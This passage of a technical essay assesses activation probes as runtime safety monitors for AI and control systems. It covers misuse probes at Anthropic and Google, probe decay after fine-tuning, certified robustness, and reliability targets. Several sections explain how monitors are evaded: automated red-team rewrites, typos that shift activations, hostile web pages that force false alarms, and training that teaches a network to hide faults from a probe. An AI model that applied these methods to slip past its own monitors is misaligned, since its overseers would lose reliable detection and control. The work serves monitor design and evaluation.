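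The probe also makes different mistakes from the classifier. On attempted attacks, the probe's scores matched the larger classifier's less closely than the smaller classifier's scores did. This helps explain why the probe and classifier worked better together than either did alone. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts to break the final system.

A second check can't catch a fault that the first one doesn't escalate. If the probe escalates 95% of faults and the classifier confirms 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%. An operator who wants fewer misses has to lower the probe's threshold and run more second checks.

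Anthropic seems to have kept the design. *Section 3*, an outside summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, lists probes as the monitors for cyber misuse. NeuralTrust, a security company, describes the cyber safeguards of Claude Opus 5 as a probe on all traffic followed by a language-model classifier. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, these safeguards match those of Claude Fable 5 with one change.

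Fable 5 also has something close to a Simplex switch. Its system card mentions a safeguard for requests about developing frontier language models that "triggers fallback to an Opus model". The trigger may be a probe, a classifier or both. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz estimates that the model's safeguards fire on about 5% of ordinary queries. The Opus model is less capable but, unlike a classical fallback, has no proof of safety.

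### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues use probes to flag requests for help with cyber-attacks. The probes use activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and score only the input, before the model replies. These requests are hard for a monitor to identify because a request to find a weakness in someone else's program looks much like a request to find one in your own.

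The existing probes failed on long inputs. The team trained them on short prompts, then hid attack requests among computer code in inputs that mostly ran to hundreds of thousands of tokens. A probe that averages over all tokens dilutes the attack's signal until it disappears. An attention probe has a milder form of the same problem. If it gives each of 20 attack tokens 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token, the attack receives 99% of the total weight in a 200-token prompt, but only 2% among 900,000 ordinary tokens.

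Taking the highest score avoids dilution, but a million tokens give a harmless input a million chances to produce one misleading score.

The team's new designs look for a strong signal in one place while limiting the effect of any single token:

- **MultiMax** learns several sets of weights, finds the highest-scoring token for each, and adds these scores up.
- The **rolling attention probe** calculates an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest. The team selected this one for further tests.
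- **AlphaEvolve**, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the best, tried about 2,500 designs. It arrived at variants of MultiMax by itself.

| Classifier | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long inputs | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
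| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% |
| Rolling attention probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| AlphaEvolve's final design | 0.1% | 1.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

Training on long inputs also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much. The rolling attention probe still missed 26% of conversations that turned malicious over several turns, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%.

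Kramár and colleagues ranked the classifiers by a weighted average of all their error rates, including those on jailbreaks. The average was 2.6% for the rolling attention probe and 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which costs more than 10,000 times as much to run. The paper gives missed attacks a weight of 5 and false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, but its published averages match its error rates only if missed attacks have a weight of 2. With a weight of 5, the averages would be about 4.2% and 3.1%, a larger gap between the probe and the language model than the paper suggests.

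Combining the probe with a language model gave the best results. The system lets a request through if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper one, and sends it to Gemini 2.5 Flash if the score is in between. To set the thresholds, the team started by sending every request to the language model. They then used the probe alone for requests at the two ends of its range, beginning with those that added the least error for each call avoided. Some of these changes reduced the error, because the probe was right where the language model was wrong.

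The pair had a lower average error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. The paper gives two figures for the share of requests Flash handles at the setting with the lowest error, 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The margins of error are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much more certain than the gain in accuracy.

This arrangement would suit a Simplex system better than sending every alarm to a second check, because a very high score could switch control at once and only doubtful scores would have to wait for the check.

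Google has deployed misuse probes based on this work in public versions of Gemini. The published error rates come from test sets, not live traffic. The team warns that its methods do little against attackers who adapt to the monitor.

### Keeping a fallback available during the wait

Unlike a chatbot, which can pause while a second check runs, a drone keeps moving. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) solve this in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* by including the delay in the flight plan.

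The fast check turns a description of the scene into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with embeddings from earlier normal flights. It raises an alarm if even the most similar of these are too different. Because the embeddings come from a small separate language model, this check is not an activation monitor in the sense used here, and it is more independent of the controller than one would be. The slow check uses a large language model to assess whether the anomaly is dangerous and, if so, to choose a recovery.

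Meanwhile, the planner keeps several recovery plans ready, such as landing in a car park or a field. All of them must begin with the same K commands, where K is the longest time, in steps, the slow check may take. After an alarm, the drone carries out these shared commands, so every plan is still available when the answer arrives. In practice, the drone usually slows down during these steps. Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone stays within its limits and reaches the chosen recovery area in a fixed time if the answer comes within K steps.

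In 500 simulated scenarios with K set to 1.5 seconds, the drone reached the chosen recovery area every time. It succeeded in 23% of cases with the 2023 fallback planner, which allows for no delay after the alarm, and in 15% with a planner that looked for an escape only after the danger had become clear. On a real drone, the same design did not divert the flight for an unfamiliar but harmless keyboard on the ground, but did when another drone was already on the landing spot.

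The time limit, K, is the weak point. The fast check took about 0.05 seconds on the drone's computer, but GPT-3.5, queried over the network, took 3.1 seconds on average to reason through an answer, and GPT-4 took 18.9. At 2.5 metres per second, the average speed in one simulated flight, a drone covers 47 metres in 18.9 seconds. K must be long enough for the slowest reply, not just the average one, and the system needs a default recovery that doesn't depend on the reply in case it is late.

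The proof also doesn't cover whether the answer is right. In a test on written descriptions of anomalies, GPT-4 recognised 89% of the dangerous ones and called for a recovery in 10% of the harmless ones. The second check can therefore cancel a correct alarm, which raises the whole system's missed-fault rate.

The fast check also had trouble with new surroundings. In a driving simulator, one version that worked directly on camera images had a false-alarm rate of 5%. The rate rose to 57% when its stored examples came only from other routes, because an unfamiliar street looked like an anomaly.

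### When an update makes the probe stale

A change to the model can have a similar effect, because a probe's weights fit the activations of one version. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then retested them unchanged after twelve kinds of update. The tests covered four monitoring tasks, six layers and five versions of each probe, for a total of 2,520 comparisons.

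Some of the updates used quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory. Others used LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of additional weights called an adapter. An operator can keep the adapter separate or merge it into the model. QLoRA trains an adapter on a quantized model.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
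|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (three types) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 0.8–3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization, unlike fine-tuning, is meant to preserve the model's outputs, and it seems to leave the activations nearly unchanged too. Probes for personal information degraded most, with a large drop in 57% of comparisons. The share was 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes requests and 8% for a probe that separates unsafe requests from safe ones that only sound unsafe.

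A small fall in AUROC can hide a serious loss of detection at the threshold. The high-stakes probes lost a median of 0.014 in AUROC, but their detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by about 12 percentage points. For that comparison, the threshold was reset after the update to hold the false-alarm rate at 1%. Keeping the old threshold might change the false-alarm rate as well.

Duan also tried to predict which probes would fail, using only information available before anyone tested the updated model, including the type of update, the task, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and the arrangement of the original activations. The predictions were better than simple averages from past updates, even for a type of update missing from the training data. When there was time to recheck only 30% of the probes, using the predictions to choose them caught up to 38 percentage points more of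 the large drops. The predictions were only slightly better than the averages when the model itself was new, so they can help choose which probes to test first but can't replace the tests.

In most cases the information was still in the activations but had moved. New probes trained on the updated model typically recovered 98% of the lost accuracy. A cheaper repair works without labels. The operator runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a map A from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe h to the result:

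score = h(Az), where z is the list of new activations.

For example, the two-neuron probe from earlier, φ(z) = 2z₁ − 2z₂, gives a score of 6 to an unsafe case at (4, 1). If fine-tuning swaps the roles of the two neurons, the same case produces (1, 4) and scores −6. A map that swaps them back restores the score of 6.

Duan tried this on 216 combinations of model, task, update and layer. The probe needed repair in 111 of them, and the map was enough every time. A repair counted as a success if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought it above 0.70, which is too lenient for a safety switch. Typical results were much better. For personal information, AUROC returned to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. But both models are small, and nobody has shown that the repair also restores detection at a fixed threshold.

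### A rule for revalidation

Duan recommends retesting the monitor by default after any fine-tuning. A monitor used as a safety switch must also be retested after other changes, because it depends on its calibration data and on the timing of the rest of the system. For example, Gao's AgentDojo monitor exceeded its false-alarm budget on new tasks even though the model had not changed.

| Trigger | What to test again |
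|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, a new adapter or a new model version | Everything |
| Quantization | A sample of cases first, and everything if the scores have moved |
| New tools, users, surroundings or input lengths | Everything, with data from the new conditions |
| A new threshold, alarm rule, second check or fallback | Both error rates and the total delay |
| A missed fault, or an unusual rise or fall in the number of alarms | Everything, with the new cases included |

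A full test needs four kinds of data, all from the system as it will run:

1. **Safe tasks**, to set the threshold. A false-alarm budget of 5% again needs at least 59 independent ones.
2. **Real or staged faults**, separate from those used in training. By the formula behind that minimum, if the monitor catches 59 out of 59 in time, the operator can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of faults of that kind.
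3. **Unlabelled prompts run through both the old and new models**, in case the probe needs repair. The operator therefore has to keep the old model. A repaired probe needs a new threshold and has to pass the same test.
4. **Timings under full load**, from the reading of the activations to the moment the fallback takes over, including the slowest second checks.

The operator also has to confirm that the monitor is running everywhere it should, because even an accurate classifier can't flag traffic that never reaches it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for these chats from May 2025 until April 2026.

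Until the monitor has passed, the fallback should stay in control.

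## Testing the monitor against deliberate evasion

The tests so far use faults that arise in normal use or resemble those that do, so they can't show how the monitor performs when somebody is looking for the faults it misses. If a monitor misses 5% of faults in testing and an attacker learns to produce only faults of that kind, the monitor will miss all of the attacker's faults. In the safety bound of Sinha and colleagues, such an attacker pushes the shift term towards 1, which leaves no guarantee. Researchers have shown that determined attackers can evade activation monitors.

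### Why hostility matters less in classical Simplex

The Simplex safety theorem holds for every output of the untrusted controller, whether a bug or an attacker produced it. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) applied this to security after the discovery of Stuxnet, a worm that reprogrammed industrial controllers. Stuxnet ran motors outside their safe range while operators saw normal readings. The S3A design keeps the physical plant safe even if malware has taken over the untrusted controller and its operating system.

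This works only if the malware can't reach the trusted parts. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the fallback and the monitor must run correctly in every control cycle. *An Analytical Framework for Control Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems with Safety Guarantee* (2022) adds that such designs assume that no failure is common to all components, an assumption that may not hold under attack. Mohan and colleagues therefore put the trusted parts on separate hardware. An activation monitor could also run on separate hardware, but the activations it reads would still come from the untrusted controller.

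S3A also includes an early monitor similar to an activation monitor. Control programs take almost the same time in every cycle, so the trusted hardware measures how long the controller's code runs and also checks the plant's state. In tests on an inverted pendulum, it could detect timing changes as small as 0.6 microseconds, and it caught intrusions much sooner than a state check alone. Malware that imitated the normal timing would evade the timing check, but the state check would still protect the plant. Engineers can add an activation monitor to a classical monitor in the same way, but if it replaces the state check, an attacker who defeats it defeats the whole safety system.

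### Three threat models

A threat model describes what an attacker controls and knows. The simplest case is a hostile user, who writes the request the model reads. The user can usually see whether the system refuses and can try again, but can't see the activations unless the model's weights are public.

Hostile content can also reach the model when the user is honest. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) points out that agents take in untrusted web pages, emails and tool outputs. For a vehicle, the equivalent is an object someone placed in the camera's view. The attacker may never find out whether the monitor raised an alarm, but one web page can affect every agent that reads it.

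Training can defeat the monitor even without an outside attacker. Phan and colleagues retrained their rover's network with a penalty based on the state each command would lead to, so the network could avoid the penalty only by proposing safer commands. If the penalty were based on a probe's alarm, the network might instead learn activations that no longer trigger the probe, while still driving as badly as before. The inputs would look normal. Developers should therefore keep the monitor's score out of training and retest the monitor after every update.

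### Forcing the fallback with false alarms

An attacker may also want to trigger the alarm. In a classical Simplex system, a needless switch reduces performance but not safety. But with an activation monitor, an attacker who can trigger the alarm at will can choose when a car brakes or an agent halts. For example, they could halt an agent during a database migration when half the servers have switched to the new table.

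Forced alarms can also overwhelm the people who review them. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 10,000 tasks, a hostile web page reaches one safe task in ten and always triggers the monitor. False alarms rise from about 500 to about 1,450, and at ten minutes each, the reviewers need about 240 hours instead of 83. The operator may then raise the threshold, which lets more real faults through.

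The false-alarm budget gives no protection here, because it holds only if new safe tasks resemble the calibration tasks. The best protection is a fallback that is safe whenever it starts. Recording what the agent had read before each alarm also helps, because the operator can then block the page responsible without changing the threshold.

### How well activation monitors withstand pressure

Evidence on whether activation monitors withstand deliberate evasion is mixed. The 2024 paper *Activation Monitoring* reports that they withstand adversarial pressure better than text classifiers, whatever level of access the attacker has. It also finds that the two make unrelated errors, which is a good reason to combine them.

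In the Gemini study, Kramár and colleagues tested their monitors on published jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training, and on an automated red team, in which a language model rewrote each of 431 requests for help with cyber-attacks. A judging model then checked that the answers were still harmful, so that requests made harmless by the rewriting would not count as successful attacks.

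| Monitor | False alarms, harmless security conversations | Missed, published jailbreaks | Missed, automated red team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling attention probe | 11.5% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Same design, higher threshold | 1.6% | 7.7% | 69.6% |
| Rolling attention probe, scored with MultiMax | 11.5% | 3.6% | 23.0% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 75.4% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 19.7% | 8.7% | 20.7% |
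| Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt | 13.1% | 10.6% | 33.9% |

The rolling attention probe missed fewer published jailbreaks than either language model, which agrees with the 2024 claim. But the probe missed twice as many of the red team's requests as Gemini 2.5 Flash did, although both missed 8.6% of ordinary short attacks. Good results on known attacks therefore don't show that a monitor will stop new ones.

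The same type of probe with a different scoring rule did about as well as Flash and better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the results don't show that reading text is always safer. The linear probe had the fewest misses, but only because it raises the alarm so readily. It flagged three quarters of the harmless conversations about security.

Raising the threshold cut the rolling attention probe's false-alarm rate on short ordinary prompts from 0.7% to 0.2% but increased its miss rate against the red team from 42.5% to 69.6%.

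These miss rates are for an attacker who gets one attempt per request, so a persistent attacker would probably do better. In a separate trial with 100 requests, the team gave the attacking model up to ten turns and told it after each one whether it had got past the monitor, but this worked no better than repeating the first attempt. Automated tuning of the attacker's instructions raised its success rate from 20% to 26%, so the result also depends on the effort put into the attack.

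### A certified radius for a linear probe

Testing can only show which attacks failed, whereas a certificate rules out every attack within a stated limit. For a linear probe, the certificate takes one line of algebra. The score is s = w·z + b, so if the activations z change by δ, the score changes by w·δ. The worst change of a given size points directly against w and lowers the score by ‖w‖‖δ‖, where ‖ ‖ is the length of a list of numbers, the square root of the sum of their squares. An alarm with threshold t therefore survives any change for which

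‖δ‖ < (s − t)/‖w‖.

The two-neuron probe from earlier, 2z₁ − 2z₂, gives an unsafe case at (4, 1) a score of 6. The length of its weights is √8, or 2.83. With a threshold of 2, the certified radius is (6 − 2)/2.83 = 1.41. The nearest point at which the alarm stops is (3, 2), which is that distance away.

The same calculation applies to forced false alarms. If a safe case has a score of −4, no change smaller than (2 + 4)/2.83 = 2.12 can trigger the alarm.

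### Why that radius says little about the input

Attackers can move a model's activations a long way with a tiny change to the input. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) measured how ordinary typos affect the activations of three language models. A single typo rotated the activation vector at that token by 43 to 56 degrees on average and hardly changed its length. For comparison, in one of these models, the activations at the end of two different prompts were typically 34.6 degrees apart.

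Turning activations of length R by an angle θ moves them a distance of 2R sin(θ/2). For R = 100, a turn of 43 degrees moves them by 73, and a turn of 56 degrees moves them by 94. A certified radius of 10 would not cover even one typo, which a person reading the message would barely notice.

With a few typing slips per message, a probe that read only the last token of the user's message missed 14.6% of malicious requests at a 1% false-alarm rate, up from 2.6% without the slips. Its miss rate rose more than fivefold, but its AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. The slips were the kind a hurried person makes, and nobody had optimized them against the probe.

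Much of this damage was repairable. The disturbance faded within about ten tokens, so David and colleagues added a short fixed text after the message and retrained the probe to read the activations at the end of that text. Detection with typos rose to 98.7%. Probes that combined activations from the whole message lost at most half a percentage point, although heavier noise still affected them. These repairs improve the test results but provide no guarantees about the input.

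### Certifying changes to the input

To convert an activation radius into an input radius, engineers need a Lipschitz bound, which is a number L such that the activations never move by more than L times the change in the input. The alarm then stays on under any input change smaller than the activation radius divided by L. With an activation radius of 1.41 and L = 10, the input radius is 0.141.

Ordinary language models have no useful bound of this kind because standard self-attention, the operation that lets a transformer combine information from different tokens, has no finite bound over all inputs. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) modified the transformer to enforce one. A model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 predicted the next token correctly 21% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match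 the ordinary model, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴, which makes the certified input radius practically zero.

The real network is far less sensitive than the bound allows. Its largest activation on a test batch was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. The bound is loose because it multiplies worst cases that never occur together, and a bound for a middle layer alone might be smaller. But a certificate still has to use the proven bound.

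*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) reports that deciding exactly whether a prediction withstands every small input change is NP-complete for common networks, which rules out running such checks live on a network of any useful size. Adversarial training, in which developers train a network on attacks, makes the network more robust but does not guarantee robustness.

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) lists randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the best current approaches to certified robustness for one common measure of input change. Smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote. A clearer majority lets it certify robustness to a larger change, though there is a small probability that the certificate is wrong.

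*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) used this approach to certify the detection of harmful prompts. The tests covered 50 prompts with a million samples each and took about two weeks on eight GPUs. That may be acceptable for a laboratory test, but it is too slow for a switch that has to act within milliseconds.

### Provably robust pattern monitors

Certificates are more practical for small image networks. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, improved the on/off monitor that Cheng and colleagues had introduced two years earlier. Instead of accepting every pattern within a chosen number of differences, the new method works out which neurons a small disturbance could actually switch:

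1. Take a training image and allow each of its pixel values to change by up to Δ.
2. Calculate the lowest and highest value that each monitored neuron could then have.
3. If a neuron could be either on or off, store both possibilities.

Suppose a training image produces the pattern 1100, and a change within Δ could switch on the third neuron but affect no other. The monitor stores both 1100 and 1110, so no image within Δ of the training image can raise an alarm.

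Cheng tested this on a small laboratory race track. False alarms fell from 0.62% to 0.125%, and the monitor detected darkness, construction sites and ice on the track at about the same rate as before.

The proof protects against forced false alarms only near the training images, and it does not cover evasion, because a dangerous input could match any pattern the monitor adds. With a large enough Δ, the monitor would accept every input. Cheng found a similar problem in practice, where some monitors with no false alarms rarely raised any alarm at all.

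Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, prove the opposite. Their method ensures that an unfamiliar image can't gain high confidence through small changes. It combines an ordinary classifier with a second network that estimates the probability that an image is familiar. If this estimate can't exceed q anywhere within the allowed changes, and there are K classes, the confidence of the combined system is at most

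q(K − 1)/K + 1/K.

With ten classes and q = 0.2, the confidence can't exceed 0.28, whatever the classifier does. A system that rejects anything below 0.5 would reject every altered version of that image.

Meinke and colleagues deliberately leave out attacks on familiar images, so an attacker could still force false alarms. The certificate also comes from a separate network that reads the image rather than the classifier's activations.

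### Tramèr's test for claims that sound too good

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that detecting tampering with an image is closely related to classifying the image correctly despite the tampering. A detector that withstands changes of size ε can be turned into a classifier that withstands changes of size ε/2, although the classifier may be far too slow to use.

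The detector here is a classifier that may also reject an input. It must classify the original image correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either give the correct answer or reject it. To classify an altered image, the new classifier does the following:

1. If the detector accepts the image, use its answer.
2. If not, search within ε/2 for an image that the detector accepts, and use the answer for that one.

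If the attacker moved the image by at most ε/2, the search can always succeed, because the original is within ε/2 of the altered image and the detector accepts it. Any other image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original. The detector correctly classifies every image it accepts within that distance, so the search still gives the right answer.

This lets researchers check detection claims against results in robust classification, a much better-studied problem. One detector's results implied 75% accuracy against changes of size 2.9 and therefore, by the theorem, a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30% accuracy. Of the 14 published detectors that Tramèr examined, 12 implied a similar breakthrough that their developers had never mentioned. The main reason for these results was that most developers had tested fixed attacks rather than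 attacks adapted to their detector.

Many of these detectors applied simple statistical tests to a network's internal features, much as activation monitors do. The theorem means that a claim of near-perfect robustness needs unusually strong evidence, but it doesn't prove that such a monitor must fail, since a robust one might exist and the conversion is impractically slow. The definition counts rejecting any altered image as a success, even if the alteration was harmless, so a detector could meet it and still let an attacker easily force false alarms.

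### What a test report should state

Tramèr could not derive a useful bound from papers that gave only an AUROC. Someone deciding whether to rely on a safety switch has the same difficulty, and needs at least the following:

- **Access:** whether the attackers controlled the request, the surroundings or the training, and whether they could see alarms, activations or model weights.
- **Effort:** how many attempts they made per task, how much time and computation they had, and whether they knew how the monitor worked and adapted to it.
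- **Detection at the deployed threshold:** the share of attacks stopped before any harm, with the false-alarm rate at the same threshold and in the same decision unit.
- **Forced alarms:** how often the attackers could trigger the fallback during a safe task, and whether it worked each time.

A useful entry might read: "The attackers wrote web pages for the agent to read. They knew the monitor's design and could see when it raised an alarm, but had no access to activations or weights. They had ten attempts at each of 200 tasks. At the deployed threshold, which stops 1% of safe tasks, they completed a harmful action in 30 of the tasks and caused a needless halt in 50."

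Results from different tests aren't comparable without these details. The Gemini probe's miss rate is a share of requests, while Anthropic's figure is one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, so comparing them doesn't show which system is harder to evade.

If no attack succeeds, the operator can't use the earlier rule that catching 59 faults out of 59 shows a miss rate below 5%. That rule requires future faults to come from the same distribution as the tested ones, and a new attacker can try something else.

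## Which guarantees carry over

A Simplex system relies on a proof because tests can't rule out every future fault or attack. An assessor would first check the proof's premises, then determine how much of the proof still holds when activations replace the state model.

### The premises of the guarantee

| Premise | Verified monitor | Activation monitor on its own |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor knows the true state | Holds, within the known error of the sensors | Fails, because a score does not give the distance to the wall |
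| Someone has checked that the fallback works from the state where it takes over | Holds, because the switch comes inside the safe set or the monitor has tested the stored plan | Uncertain, because the alarm may come outside the safe set |
| The controller may output anything | Holds | Fails, because a dangerous command with normal-looking activations goes through |
| The check has unlimited time | Holds in effect, because a late check counts as a rejection | Fails if the absence of an alarm counts as permission |

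The last row needs explanation because no real monitor has unlimited time. Mehmood and colleagues cap the computing time and use the stored plan as the default. OpenAI's guide for agent developers, *Misalignment monitoring*, describes the opposite default, in which the monitor runs alongside the agent. A harmful action may therefore be complete before the monitor identifies it, and stopping the agent does not undo the action.

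The classical proof also depends on an accurate model of how the system moves. Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees derived from a model are invalid if the real system deviates significantly from it. An activation monitor does not need such a model, but it depends on future faults affecting the activations in much the same way as the recorded ones did. Engineers can test a model of a car's brakes by braking on a wet road, but they have no comparable test for whether future faults will resemble the recorded ones.

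### Adding the alarm to a verified monitor

In the safest arrangement, a Black-Box Simplex system keeps its verified monitor, and the activation alarm can only veto new plans. Let V(x, p) be true if the verified monitor accepts plan p in state x, and let A be true if the activation alarm is on. The combined monitor accepts a plan when

V(x, p) and not A.

The safety theorem requires a correct monitor, meaning one that accepts only permanently safe plans. The combined monitor is correct if the verified one is:

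1. Suppose the combined monitor accepts a plan.
2. Then V(x, p) is true, so the verified monitor accepts the plan too.
3. The verified monitor is correct, so the plan is permanently safe.

The safety theorem therefore applies to the combined monitor, whatever the controller does. The proof doesn't depend on how the alarm works, so it holds even if the probe is out of date or an attacker controls it. At worst the alarm is always on, and the system carries out its stored plan and then repeats the last command forever.

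In the earlier example, the car was 7.5 from the wall at a speed of 2, and its controller proposed full acceleration. The verified monitor would have accepted the plan +1, −1, −1, −1, 0. If a false alarm blocks that plan, the car follows its stored plan, for example −1, −1, 0, and slows to a speed of 1. A second later the alarm may be off, and the controller can resume control.

The proof covers only a veto that leads to the stored plan. If the alarm instead cut the engines of one of the simulated F-16s, the aircraft would follow a path that nobody had checked. A missing score also has to count as an alarm, or the system could wait for it and act too late. Mehmood and colleagues suggest running the untrusted controllers on separate hardware so that they can't crash the trusted software, and the same precaution makes sense for the activation monitor. In an ordinary Simplex system with a checked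 fallback, the alarm can switch control early because the fallback works from every state in the safe set.

The transparency guarantee does not carry over, because its theorem requires a monitor that accepts every permanently safe plan, and a single false alarm violates that condition. The F-16 controllers choose a command every two seconds, so a ten-minute flight involves 300 decisions. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per decision and independent alarms, 95% of flights would have at least one interruption. Most interruptions would last two seconds, but a burst of false alarms could keep the aircraft circling.

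The safety proof does not rely on the activation monitor, so engineers can refit the probe or change its threshold without repeating the proof. The activation monitor's alarm can still help if one of the proof's premises fails, for example if a perception fault gives the verified monitor the wrong position. However, the stored plan may rely on the same wrong position, so the alarm then helps only if the fallback can work without that position estimate, as the blind drones could. The activation monitor adds false alarms and some extra protection, but how much protection is unproven.

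### Replacing the verified monitor

If the activation monitor replaces the verified one, a command goes through whenever the alarm is off. What remains is a statistical claim, such as the limit that Sinha and colleagues proved. For the earlier example with 99 recorded faults, the claim might read:

A run has at least a 94% probability of staying within its safety limits, averaged over the calibration sets we might have drawn. This guarantee holds for the network, planner, threshold and mix of weather used in calibration, and only if a valid fallback plan exists at every step before the alarm.

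The assessor needs separate evidence for each of these conditions. The last one requires a model of the aircraft, so even this claim relies on part of the classical design. Without a planner that keeps a fallback available, the claim covers only how often the alarm comes in time for faults like the recorded ones, not what happens to the aircraft afterwards.

Other parts of the system can fail too, and an assessor can combine all the risks by adding up the failure probabilities, even if the failures aren't independent. If the alarm fails in 6% of runs, the fallback in 1% and the switch in 0.1%, the system is safe in at least 92.9% of runs. Bensalem and colleagues use the same rule to combine three layers of checks on a language-model agent.

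Zheng and colleagues stress that a threshold calibrated on tests is empirical evidence, not a formal guarantee. They also advise against merging proofs, test results and field observations into one confidence score, because each depends on different assumptions. For instance, a change in the weather may invalidate the data behind a vehicle's threshold even if the vehicle remains safe. The safety argument should therefore state which changes would invalidate the claim.

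### Treating a quiet monitor as permission

The third arrangement keeps the verified monitor but lets the activation monitor overrule it. This might tempt designers because a cautious safe set causes needless stops. They may reason that if the activations look normal, the controller is unlikely to do anything dangerous and can continue a little beyond the verified boundary.

Suppose the car is moving at a speed of 2 and is 5 from the wall, with one decision per second. The verified rule requires a distance of 7, although 4 would be enough if the controller only coasted. The activation monitor raises no alarm, so the system lets the controller continue. The controller then accelerates, and a second later the car is moving at 3 and is 2.5 from the wall, but it needs 4.5 to stop. Even with full braking, it hits the wall at a speed of 2.

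In symbols, this monitor accepts a plan when

V(x, p) or not A.

Acceptance no longer implies that the plan is permanently safe, so the proof fails at the second step. The stored plan may now be unsafe, so if the verified monitor rejects the next command, the system may have nothing safe to carry out instead. An assessor should look carefully for this arrangement, because a diagram of it still shows a verified monitor and a checked fallback. A designer who wants fewer needless stops can enlarge the safe set by proof, as Maderbacher and colleagues did.

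### The distance to one in a billion

Hobbs and colleagues cite the standard for commercial aviation, which calls a failure "extremely improbable" if its probability is about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Suppose an untrusted controller has a dangerous fault once in 10,000 hours, and every missed fault causes a crash. The monitor's missed-fault rate then has to be 10⁻⁵, because

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁹.

The formula that gave 59 safe tasks for a 5% false-alarm budget also gives the number of faults the monitor must catch without a single miss. At 95% confidence it is

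m ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − 10⁻⁵) ≈ 299,572.

The engineers therefore need about 300,000 independent recorded faults, or about 474,000 if the monitor misses one. If they have only 59 faults and the monitor catches them all, they can claim only that the crash rate is below 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and that bound is 5,000 times too high.

At one fault per 10,000 hours, collecting 300,000 faults in service would take 3 billion flight hours, or 1,000 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each flew 3,000 hours a year. Three billion hours without a crash would also demonstrate the 10⁻⁹ rate directly, so the monitor saves no flight testing.

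A simulator could produce the faults much faster, but they would have to resemble real ones extremely closely. If one real fault in 100,000 is of a kind the simulator leaves out, and the monitor misses it, that uses up the whole allowance.

The target is easier to meet if most missed faults are harmless. If only one missed fault in 100 leads to a crash, the monitor may miss one fault in 1,000, and 2,995 recorded faults are enough. The engineers would then have to justify the one-in-100 figure, probably with a closed-loop model like the one for TaxiNet, and they would have to rely on that model's assumptions.

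A verified monitor doesn't reach 10⁻⁹ through testing either. Its proof covers every state and command in the model at once. Engineers still have to show that the brakes, sensors and computers behave as the model assumes. That takes a lot of work and can go wrong, as it did with the delivery robot that strayed by several metres, but they can examine those parts one by one.

### What the monitor shares with the controller

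Two monitors can reach the target with fewer recorded faults if their misses are independent. If each misses 0.3% of faults, a rate that about 1,000 recorded faults are enough to test, both miss only about one fault in 110,000. But if one fault in 1,000 blinds a camera that both rely on, both miss at least one in 1,000. Showing by testing that such shared failures are rarer than one in 100,000 would again take 300,000 faults. Engineers therefore have to argue from the design that the monitors are independent, by showing that they share no part that could make both miss the same fault.

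An activation monitor isn't independent of the controller it supervises. It relies on the controller's sensors and weights, and usually runs on the same processor. A memory error that corrupts a steering command may also corrupt the activations, and if a shared processor freezes, the monitor stops producing scores.

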